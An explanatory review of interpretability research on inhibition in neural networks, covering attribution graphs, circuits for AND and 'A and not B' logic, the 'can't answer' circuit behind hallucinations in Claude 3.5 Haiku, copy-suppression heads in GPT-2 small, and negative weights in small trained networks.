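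A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. Ameisen and colleagues mention a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. This is also a case of "A and not B", so even a feature with a positive-sounding label can depend on inhibition. Training smaller parts of a dictionary, as well as the whole, to reconstruct the activations reduces absorption. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model Gemma 2 2B in which this lowered one measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05.

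### How to build an attribution graph

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. MLP layers work on one token at a time, while attention layers move information between tokens. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

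The replacement is imperfect. In a test on prompts where the 18-layer model was right but not very confident, the replacement with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the model only half the time. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the part of each MLP output that the transcoder misses, as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from the others, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The result reproduces the model's output exactly, but only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

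With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The error terms become nodes of the graph, alongside the tokens, active features and candidate outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation. The weight w(s→t) measures how well the direction that s writes matches the direction that t reads, after any frozen attention has moved the signal between tokens. Suppose that s writes (2, −1), t reads (1, 3), and both are on the same token. Leaving attention aside, the weight is 2·1 + (−1)·3 = −1. If s has an activation of 4, the edge is −4, and s inhibits t even though its own activation is positive. If t also receives edges of 7 and 2, its total input is 5, and t is active if this exceeds its threshold.

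Real graphs contain such edges too. When the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball-related features have positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

Freezing attention means the graph cannot explain why the model attended to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues give a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model found that word by looking for what had followed "Aunt".

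### Pruning and scoring the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node. Inputs of 7, 2 and −4 become shares of 7/13, 2/13 and 4/13. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of each node on every other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

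where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on. The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the likely outputs and keeps those that account for about 80% of the total. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Because the ranking uses absolute values, a strong inhibitory edge is as likely to be kept as an equally strong excitatory one. If a feature raises an output along one path and lowers it by the same amount along another, its net effect is zero, but both paths still add to its influence.

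Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and tokens rather than error terms. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them, completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. Replacement is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that run only through features.

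On one example prompt, the graph from Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. On the same prompt, ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features score 0.78 and 0.37. The cross-layer version also scores higher on average over a larger set of prompts. Shorter paths probably help, because a single error term excludes a path from the replacement score. For another prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the ordinary one. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on the small models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

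A graph can score highly even if the model does not work the way the graph suggests. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated (switched off) every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed. A feature's influence in the graph had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it, so the graphs rank connections by strength fairly well. Because influence has no sign, the comparison used the absolute size of each effect and did not test whether the graph distinguishes excitation from inhibition.

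Another test compared the effects of making the same change in the model and in its replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The effects matched much less closely in later layers.

### Conjunctions in an addition circuit

Arithmetic gives some of the clearest examples of conjunctive features. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features respond to the last digit of one number. Others, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, respond only when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. These lookup table features excite features for sums ending in 5, while a separate path estimates the size of the sum. Together the two paths give 95.

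The model needs an intermediate step because no single feature can detect a given sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose a feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its input is the sum of a contribution from the first number, g, and one from the second, h. Rearranging the terms gives

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If both brackets on the left exceed the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This holds for weights of any sign, and a single threshold neuron cannot compute XOR for the same reason.

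Conjunctive features can let an addition circuit detect that a sum ends in 5 without inhibition. Ten combinations of last digits give such a sum, counting 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 separately. In an idealised version of the circuit, each combination has its own AND feature, and "ends in 5" is the OR of the ten. ReLU neurons with non-negative weights cannot compute OR in general, but at most one of these ten features is active at a time, so adding them gives the right answer.

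Experiments on the model partly confirm this account. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the activations of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9. Doing the same to the features for the final 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92.

### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

If every conjunctive feature needed its own neuron, a layer could compute only as many of them as it has neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, illustrate a way around this limit with a hand-built layer that computes x3 AND x6, x2 AND x4, and x7 AND x9. Every neuron has a bias of −1. The inputs x3 and x6 both have weights of 1 to neurons 4 and 10, and weights of 0 to all the others. Neurons 4 and 10 therefore both compute

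ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1)

Each of these neurons computes x3 AND x6 by itself. The set of neurons that compute an AND is its code, and the next layer can read the AND by averaging their outputs.

Using two neurons for a single AND is wasteful, but different ANDs can share neurons. In this layer, the codes for x2 AND x4 and for x7 AND x9 share neuron 2. The table shows the case where each code also has one neuron of its own.

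| Inputs on | Neuron 2 | Other neuron for x2 AND x4 | Other neuron for x7 AND x9 | Average for x2 AND x4 | Average for x7 AND x9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| x2, x7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| x2, x4, x7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1½ | 1 |

With two inputs on, a true AND gives an average of 1 and a false one gives at most ½, so a cut-off between these values can tell them apart. With three inputs on, the average for x7 AND x9 also reaches 1, although x9 is off. Larger codes reduce this noise. If each code had six neurons and the codes still shared only one, the false average in the last row would be 1/3. The method uses only non-negative weights, and it depends on sparse inputs and on codes that overlap little.

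*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* studies how to compute the AND of every pair of m inputs. Using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs. The paper instead connects each input to a random set of neurons with weights of 1 and biases of −1. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair approximates their AND. For a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m, or roughly as √m if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These bounds describe growth at very large m, and Shi and colleagues note that the first contains a factor of (log m)⁸, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

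Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a limit on such savings in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider an architecture whose parameters can be set to compute any ordered list of m′ pairwise ANDs. The same ANDs can appear in m′! different orders, and each order needs its own parameter setting. Distinguishing these settings takes log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log₂ m′. If each parameter has a constant number of bits, the network needs Ω(m′ log m′) parameters. A fixed number of layers with n neurons each has on the order of n² weights, so the network also needs Ω(√(m′ log m′)) neurons.

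They also construct networks with O(√m′ · log m′) neurons. For a million ANDs, ignoring constants, the lower bound is about 4,500 neurons and the construction uses about 20,000. The lower bound applies to an architecture that has to handle every such list, so one particular set of ANDs may need fewer neurons, as the set of all pairs does. Superposition helps less with computing features than with storing them, because a layer of n neurons can represent a number of features exponential in n, but for these tasks it can compute only O(n²/log n).

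The savings shrink as more inputs become active. Adler and Shavit's construction allows two active inputs, and allowing v of them multiplies the number of neurons by a factor on the order of v·2ᵛ·log m. For ten active inputs, v·2ᵛ is 10,240. Errors can also come in groups, because many ANDs use the same signals. Li, Jiang and colleagues show in *The Ball and the Box* (2026) that, for one layer of threshold gates with random feature directions, keeping the expected number of errors near zero can take more dimensions than getting every output right with high probability. Even when errors are rare, their expected number can stay high because many outputs can be wrong at once.

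### Where the constructions still need inhibition

A single layer of ANDs doesn't need inhibitory weights, but a deep network also has to stop noise from building up. Adler and Shavit add steps that turn small values into 0 and values near 1 into exactly 1. A function that does this levels off, so a ReLU network needs inhibitory weights to compute it, as it does for the square root.

Functions that are not monotone need inhibition as well, but it can wait until after the ANDs, as in the XOR network with its single weight of −2. Similarly:

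A and not B = A − (A AND B)

Every Boolean function is a sum of ANDs with positive and negative weights, plus a constant. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* uses this fact to extend its method from ANDs to other small circuits. The sum can have exponentially many terms, but it is shorter when few inputs are on. If at most two inputs are on, every AND of three or more inputs is 0. The test for whether all inputs are off is then 1, minus the sum of the inputs, plus the sum of their pairwise ANDs. This supports the view that researchers can start with positive, conjunctive features and add inhibition later, as long as few inputs are on.

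Small trained networks learn codes like the hand-built one. Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to compute an OR of eight ANDs. The two inputs of each AND had almost identical weights to the hidden neurons that excite the output. For instance, x3 and x11, which form one AND, both had positive weights to the same six neurons, while x3 and x4, which belong to different ANDs, shared only two. In further experiments, given enough training data, the researchers could almost always recover all the pairs from the first layer's weights. The networks also contained neurons that inhibit the output, so the positive codes are only part of how they work.

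Being able to read an AND from a layer is only weak evidence that the network uses it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* proves that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable. Researchers therefore have to show that later layers use a conjunctive feature, for example by changing its activation and observing the effect.

### The assumption that active features are enough

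Ameisen and colleagues state that their method assumes "only active features are involved in the mechanism underlying a model's responses." This assumption reduces a search through millions of features to a graph that a person can read. With the default pruning, their graph for another acronym had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

The approach also depends on the dictionary's features matching the model's own. Shi and colleagues describe a test with artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Sparse autoencoders with JumpReLU explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. Another type of sparse autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same test. A good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that the features are correct.

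A feature with an activation of 0 adds nothing to any later sum, so the active features, the tokens and the error terms together account for every input in the graph. Leaving out inactive features therefore cannot lower the completeness or replacement score. Even with the right features, a graph could score 1 on both and still not show why the model gave one answer instead of another, if the reason was that a feature was suppressed.

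## The case that suppression has to be traced

Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a circuit in which a feature's inactivity can explain the model's answer. Researchers at Anthropic found it in 2025 while studying hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make up. The circuit helps determine whether the model answers a question or responds that it doesn't know.

### The "can't answer" circuit

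The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model does not recognise this name, and its output was an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the output was "Basketball".

The apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant excite this group, so it is on by default. The words "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate "unfamiliar name" features, which excite the group further. Other features push the model to name a sport, but their effect is weaker, so the model apologizes.

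When the question is about Michael Jordan, features related to the player excite "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features weaken or turn off, and the model names a sport. In its simplest form, the circuit computes "assistant conversation and not known answer", an instance of the function "A and not B", which no monotone network can compute.

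On the Batkin question, the path to the apology is excitatory, so a graph of active features can show it. On the Jordan question, any "can't answer" feature that is inactive has no node in the default graph. The graph therefore shows what excites "Basketball", but not why the model answered instead of declining. The researchers found the missing part by comparing the two questions.

The same circuit can produce a wrong answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Recognising the name was apparently enough to suppress the default reply, even though the model had no correct answer to give. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, these features stayed off and the model replied that it could not name a paper.

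The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features' activations.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" features | The model sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate "unfamiliar name" features | The model does not decline to answer |
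| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | The model makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known answer" features | The model eventually declines to answer |

Four of the five results fit the explanation. The third does not, because extra excitation from the "unfamiliar name" features should have brought back the apology. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

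Further evidence comes from sparse autoencoders trained on a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Some of their directions correspond to known entities and others to unknown ones. Changing these directions in the chat version of the model can make it decline questions about known entities or make up facts about unknown ones. Training the model as an assistant therefore seems to have reused a distinction the base model had already learned.

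### Gate features and injected thoughts

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another default reply that a model has to suppress. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream at layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer open-weights model from Google. They asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It reported detecting one in about 39% of the trials with an injection, and in none of the trials without one.

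To find the features responsible, the researchers selected the 200 that push the model's answer most strongly towards "No", which they call gates. The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection grows stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it. A plot of its activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

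One ReLU neuron that reads the strength directly cannot produce this shape, because its output can only rise or only fall as the strength increases. The gates therefore rely on earlier features that the researchers call evidence carriers. Each carrier responds to injections in its own preferred direction and inhibits the gates. In an idealised version with two carriers and an injection of strength s,

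gate = ReLU(2 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s))

The gate's activity is 2 without an injection, 1 when s is 1 or −1, and 0 when s is 2 or −2. Both carriers need inhibitory weights because the gate has to become less active when either carrier becomes more active. The real model has hundreds of thousands of carriers.

Three experiments support this account:

- The researchers injected a concept but reset the gates to their normal activity without an injection. This switched the gates back on, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.
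- They injected nothing but gave the gates the activity they would have after an injection. The model then reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials.
- They injected a concept but reset the carriers to their activity without an injection. For six example concepts, this roughly doubled the activity of the top-ranked gate, from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950.

The model could have worked without these gates, by using features that detect an injection and excite "Yes". The researchers therefore ran the same tests on the 200 features that push most strongly towards "Yes". Resetting them hardly changed detection, and copying their activity into a trial without an injection produced almost no reports. Anyone who tried to explain detection by the features that excite the model's answer would have picked the wrong ones.

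The top-ranked gate stays partly active after an injection, so an attribution graph could include it. But the graph would show it as a feature that favours "No" on a prompt where the model says "Yes". Its importance becomes clear only when compared with its higher activity without an injection.

The circuit explains only part of the behaviour. Across concepts, the top-ranked gate's activity correlates only weakly with detection (−0.23), and no small set of carriers is essential. The pattern is also much weaker in the base model, which reports injected thoughts about as often without an injection as with one, so the gates seem to develop mainly in later training. Injecting a vector is an artificial disturbance, and the experiment does not show how often ordinary prompts depend on such gates.

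### Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers found suppression in language models before they could draw attribution graphs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, completes a sentence about a trip to a shop. The sentence mentions Mary and John together, then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the name that appears only once.

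Much of the computation happens in attention heads, several of which make up each attention layer. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. The better the match, the more the head attends to that token and the more information it takes from it. A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so attending less to one token means attending more to others.

The circuit has three main steps. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared and record its earlier position. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to change the queries of the name mover heads so that they pay less attention to John. The name movers then attend mostly to Mary and copy that name to the output.

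Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested the second step by path patching, which changes a head's effect along one path without changing its other effects. They replaced the signals that the four S-inhibition heads send to the name movers' queries with signals from a sentence with three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the model's preference for "Mary" fell.

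They also wrote sentences in which both names appear twice. If the model avoids repeated names, the second "Mary" should weaken its preference for Mary. The model preferred John in 23.4% of these sentences, compared with 0.7% of the originals. When another "John" was added instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the longer text alone was not the cause.

As in the Aunt Sally example, an attribution graph with frozen attention could show that the model copied "Mary", but not that the S-inhibition heads had reduced the name movers' attention to "John".

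### Negative heads and copy suppression

Two other heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer, then head), lower the score of the name they attend to, which is usually Mary, the correct answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues called them negative name movers and suggested that they keep the model from being too confident when it might be wrong.

These heads are easy to overlook because the model can complete the task without them. The model's output scores, or logits, favor Mary by 3.56 on average, and the full circuit of 26 heads reproduces 87% of that preference, leaving a gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit that leaves out the negative heads and some backup heads had a gap of only 0.1. But when the researchers removed further parts from both the model and the simpler circuit, the two behaved much less alike, so the earlier match in output did not show that the simpler circuit was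 complete.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that head 10.7 has a more general role. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because that word has just appeared. This prediction causes head 10.7 to attend to the earlier "love" and lower its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

The head's weights fit this description. In a simplified test, for 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head attended most strongly to the word the model was predicting. In 84.70% of cases, the word it attended to was among the ten it suppressed most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, the remaining part accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

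Copy suppression also makes it harder to measure the importance of other heads. When the researchers removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, the model predicted Mary less strongly, so the negative heads suppressed it less, which made up for part of the damage. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Someone who removes a name mover and looks only at the final answer may therefore underestimate how much it normally contributes. McDougall and colleagues also warn that methods that look only for components that help produce an answer can miss negative ones.

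### Evidence from newer studies

Training can reveal what happens when copying develops before suppression. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested copies of Pythia models saved throughout training on the task with Mary and John. Early on, the models preferred the wrong name. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model with 160 million parameters chose the correct name 31.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, even as its general ability to predict text kept improving. The same dip occurred in nine further training runs.

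At this stage, some heads already copy the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name improved the model's preference for the correct name. The head that later suppresses John does not do so yet, and less than 1% of its attention goes to the repeated mention. When Dahiya and Blondin put the fully trained version of this head into the early model, the preference for the correct name rose by 35% to 68% of what the model gains over training, depending on its size. Missing suppression therefore explains much of the early models' shortfall, but not all of it.

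Larger models also use suppression when they list several answers. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At every step, the models' MLP layers promote all three answers, including those already given. From layer 28 onwards, attention heads lower the scores of the earlier answers, and the MLP layers strengthen this effect.

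Yan and Jia tested the role of the earlier answers by adding noise to their tokens and then restoring the activations of selected parts of the model. The largest resulting change in the probability of the next answer was about 0.55. The models also use earlier answers to recall new ones, so this number does not measure suppression alone.

The evidence from negated questions is more mixed. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines five attention heads in Gemma 3 12B that help suppress the original answer when a question is negated. Restoring these heads to their activity on the question without the negation moved the model's preference 21.4% back towards the original answer on a normalised scale, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%.

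*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that models more often build a representation of the negated concept than suppress the positive one. In one case of suppression, where the positive answer was "Europe", attention layers lowered the scores of related words such as "Europeans". An AI annotator found related words among those suppressed in just over 30% of examples. A feature for the negated concept can excite the correct answer directly, so an explanation that covers only excitation may be enough for many of these questions.

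### Why a banana detector needs inhibition

The most explicit argument for studying inhibition comes from research on vision. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) ask how a network could have a feature that responds to bananas but not to the similar-looking bills of ducks. They argue that a feature is useful only if it is discriminative, responding to some things and not to others. If the colour and shape of a duck's bill excite the banana feature, something else in the image has to inhibit it.

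Researchers usually study a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. The images that push its input furthest below zero are less useful for studying inhibition, because ReLU turns both −1 and −100 into 0, so pushing a negative input even lower has no effect on the rest of the network. These images are also hard to interpret. In an experiment, people could predict which image would inhibit a feature most in the network's first layer, but not in later layers.

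Hamblin and colleagues instead look for maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time. They estimate how much each unit in an earlier layer contributes to the feature's input by multiplying the unit's activation by the slope of that input with respect to the unit. E+ is the sum of all the positive contributions, and E− is the total size of the negative ones. The feature's input is then approximately

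E+ − E−

Suppose an image produces contributions of 6, 3, −2 and −8 to a feature's input. E+ is 9, E− is 10 and the input is −1, so ReLU sets the feature to 0. A blank image might have E+ = E− = 0 and give the same result. The feature is off in both cases, but only the first image would activate it if the inhibition were removed.

The approximation works well between most layers. In several vision models, E+ − E− correlated almost perfectly with the scores for different image classes. The approximation failed for contributions calculated directly from the pixels.

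They applied the method to one of InceptionV1's curve detectors. Their plot of E+ against E− separates four kinds of image:

| E+ | E− | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A curve in the preferred orientation |
| Low | High | A curve in the opposing orientation |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | A patch of uniform colour |
| High | High | Features that excite and inhibit the detector at once |

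In some of the tense images, a preferred curve appears in one place and an inhibitory curve in another. In others, the excitation and inhibition come from the same place because different units respond to different properties of it. If the detector stays off for a tense image, its activation alone would not distinguish that image from a uniform patch.

This evidence is less direct than the experiments on language models. The arithmetic shows that a feature's input would be higher without the negative contributions, but Hamblin and colleagues did not test the curve detector by removing its inhibitory weights. They also warn that superposition can produce high values of E+ and E− even when an image contains nothing relevant to the feature.

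### How common is suppression?

One objection is that researchers chose these examples because they were interesting or because the methods worked on them. Anthropic's researchers say that their published case studies are successes and that their method failed to explain many other behaviours. Researchers had also already studied the curve detector more than most units. The examples show that suppression can decide an answer, but not that it usually does.

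Broader surveys of neurons suggest that suppression is common, at least near a model's output. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) defines suppression neurons as those that lower the probability of a group of related tokens and leave most others almost unchanged. One such neuron suppresses tokens that contain an opening bracket. Prediction neurons instead raise the probability of a group of tokens.

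In five versions of GPT-2 medium that started from different random weights, prediction neurons become more common after the middle layers. At the very end, the balance suddenly shifts towards suppression neurons. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) also finds the highest density of suppression neurons in the final layers of every model it covers. In the last few layers, they outnumber prediction neurons.

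Suppression also occurs among neurons that detect particular tokens. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that over 80% of these neurons push the model's output away from the token that activates them. The model thus removes information about the current token while it predicts the next one. Researchers had thought that later additions only obscured this information.

Many suppression neurons may only adjust the model's confidence. Those that suppress years, for example, are far more active when the next token is a year. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* suggests that they respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they work with prediction neurons to produce a better estimate. Anthropic's researchers often found similar features in the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One lowers the score of "Austin" when that is the likely next word, though the model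 may still output it.

A neuron that suppresses a word is active, so a graph of active components can include it. The surveys therefore do not count cases like the Michael Jordan question, where the features that explain the answer may be inactive. They show that negative effects on the output are widespread, but not how often a model's answer depends on keeping an earlier feature off.

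## Do negative weights in trained networks compute or cancel noise?

An explanation of a model can start with excitation and add inhibition later if most negative weights only offset interference between features. This interference occurs in superposition, where features share neurons, so an active feature also excites neurons that serve other features. Leaving out the weights that offset it loses little of the model's logic, but the explanation would miss much of that logic if most negative weights compute functions such as "A and not B".

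### Negative witnesses

Adler and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean formulas they chose, so they knew what logic the weights had to contain. They trained one network on an OR of eight ANDs, which is a monotone function. Eight of its 16 hidden neurons would have been enough, each computing one AND with positive weights, because the output could test whether any of them was active.

Training produced a different solution, in which the ANDs share neurons and some hidden neurons inhibit the output. Adler and colleagues call these inhibitory neurons negative witnesses, because their activity is evidence that the answer is 0.

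x4 shares two of the six excitatory neurons for x3 AND x11, so switching on x3 and x4 produces a weaker version of the signal that x3 and x11 produce together. Neuron 3, a negative witness, offsets this signal. It has positive weights on x3 and x4 and a negative weight on x11. The table shows an idealised version, in which all weights are 1 or −1 and each excitatory neuron has a bias of −1.

| Inputs on | Right answer | Total from excitatory neurons | Activity of neuron 3 | Output |
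|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x11 | 1 | 6 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 | 6 |
| x3, x4 | 0 | 2 | ReLU(1 + 1) = 2 | 0 |

If only two inputs were ever on, a cut-off between 2 and 6 would make neuron 3 unnecessary, but the training examples had up to six on. Suppose that six inputs from six different ANDs are on, and each excites six of the 16 neurons. The neurons then receive 36 units of excitation, and their biases remove at most 16, so at least 20 remain, although the right answer is 0. A true example with only x3 and x11 on produces 6. No cut-off can accept 6 and reject 20 or more, so codes of this size need some inhibition even though the formula does not.

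The negative witness cancels noise by computing a logical function. It responds to "x3 without x11", which is a case of "A and not B", and Adler and colleagues describe the negative witnesses in this network as essentially computing XOR on each pair. An explanation without them would still give the right formula, but it would not explain how the network avoids false alarms.

Adler and colleagues recover the pairs without using the signs of the weights. They take the absolute value of every first-layer weight and match each input with the one whose absolute weights correlate most closely with its own. This works because the two inputs in a pair have similar weights to the excitatory neurons and roughly opposite weights to the negative witnesses, so the absolute values are similar in both cases.

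### How much the negative neurons matter

In larger tests, the networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and each AND had four inputs. The formula was true for half of the training examples. For the false examples, the researchers chose an AND and switched on only three of its four inputs, along with some unrelated ones. About half of the hidden neurons had negative weights to the output, whether the formula had two ANDs or 64.

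This share depends on the training data. In further experiments, which Adler and colleagues mention only briefly, very few hidden neurons were negative when 90% of the examples were true. The basic training rule suggests why. Each example changes an output weight in proportion to

(right answer − network's answer) × (hidden neuron's activity)

Because the network's answer lies between 0 and 1 and a ReLU neuron's activity is never negative, true examples can only raise the output weights and false examples can only lower them. The even split between positive and negative neurons thus partly reflects the even split between true and false examples.

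Networks with several outputs also had fewer negative neurons. With 32 hidden neurons and two formulas to learn, 12 neurons inhibited both outputs, and the network got both answers right on 97.3% of test examples. With three formulas, only three or four neurons inhibited all the outputs, and the network got all three answers right on 95.05% of examples. Adler and colleagues take this as evidence that networks with one output are "over investing" in negative neurons.

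The negative neurons still do useful work. When a formula has few ANDs, a common pattern among them is one positive and three negative weights on the four inputs of an AND, with a positive bias:

ReLU(1 + 2x1 − x2 − x3 − x4)

If all four inputs are on, the sum is 0 and the neuron is inactive. If only x4 is off, the sum is 1 and the neuron inhibits the output. The neuron doesn't respond when only x1 is off, so other neurons have to detect that case.

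Adler and colleagues followed a network with 32 hidden neurons as it learned an OR of four ANDs. The excitatory neurons had nearly reached their final patterns by the second pass through the data, but the error was still around 55%. The error disappeared only after many negative neurons had switched to the pattern above. This timing suggests that the negative neurons were crucial for this task, although removing them would have tested this more directly.

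Negative weights matter less in another task. A network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons learned to detect four consecutive 1s in a string of bits. Adler and colleagues then wrote a simple decoder that reads only the excitatory neurons. The table gives average error rates over 50 training runs.

| | False alarms | Missed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.71% | 1.65% |
| Decoder using only excitatory neurons | 6.82% | 7.66% |

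The decoder is right more than 92% of the time, and it usually finds where the pattern is, which the network never had to report. It leaves out the neurons that inhibit the output, but it keeps all the negative incoming weights of the neurons that excite the output. These excitatory neurons have many negative incoming weights, and most of them have runs of four positive weights separated by negative ones. The decoder's accuracy therefore does not show that the task needs few negative weights.

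### Formulas that need inhibition

Adler and colleagues also trained networks on formulas with a NOT in each AND. One formula was

(x8 and x17 and x20 and not x28) or (x19 and x22 and x23 and not x10)

Four excitatory neurons have positive weights on x8, x17 and x20 and a negative weight on x28. When x8, x17, x20 and an irrelevant input were on, the output was 0.9999. When x28 replaced the irrelevant input, it inhibited the excitatory neurons and activated the negative witnesses, and the output fell to 0.0015. The negative weights here help compute the formula, so anyone who ignored their signs would get it wrong.

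In tests with more formulas of this kind, the excitatory neurons had a negative weight on exactly the negated input far more often than chance. Researchers who know the formula can therefore recognise logical inhibition by the position of the negative weights, but in a language model they don't know the formula.

Inhibition can also carry the logic of a monotone function. One network learned an AND of eight ORs, each with two inputs. Adler and colleagues expected the hidden neurons to compute the ORs, but most of them detected pairs in which both inputs were off, and inhibited the output. In an idealised form, the network computes

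1 − ReLU(1 − x3 − x11) − ReLU(1 − x9 − x12) − …

with one ReLU for each OR. The result is 1 if every pair has an active input, and 0 or less otherwise. This is the double inhibition that lets ReLU neurons compute OR. Rewriting the formula as an OR of ANDs, so that positive weights would be enough, takes 2⁸ = 256 ANDs, one for each way of choosing an input from every pair. The inhibitory version needs eight hidden neurons.

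Negative weights can be part of the computation even when the target function is monotone. They correct for shared neurons in the OR of ANDs and are the main part of the computation in the AND of ORs.

### Interference weights

Superposition can create negative weights even where no neuron has to cancel anything. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study connections between features that exist only because the features share dimensions. Their simplest network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

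x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each entry of WᵀW is the effective weight from one feature to another. Each feature only has to reproduce itself, so the 9,900 weights between different features should ideally be 0, but they cannot all be 0 in 20 dimensions.

In a smaller case, three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. Each feature has a weight of 1 to itself and −½ to the other two. If only the first feature is on, the three sums are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. The negative weights only reflect the angles between the features, although they look like mutual inhibition. They cause errors when two features are on together, because they reduce each one's sum from 1 to ½.

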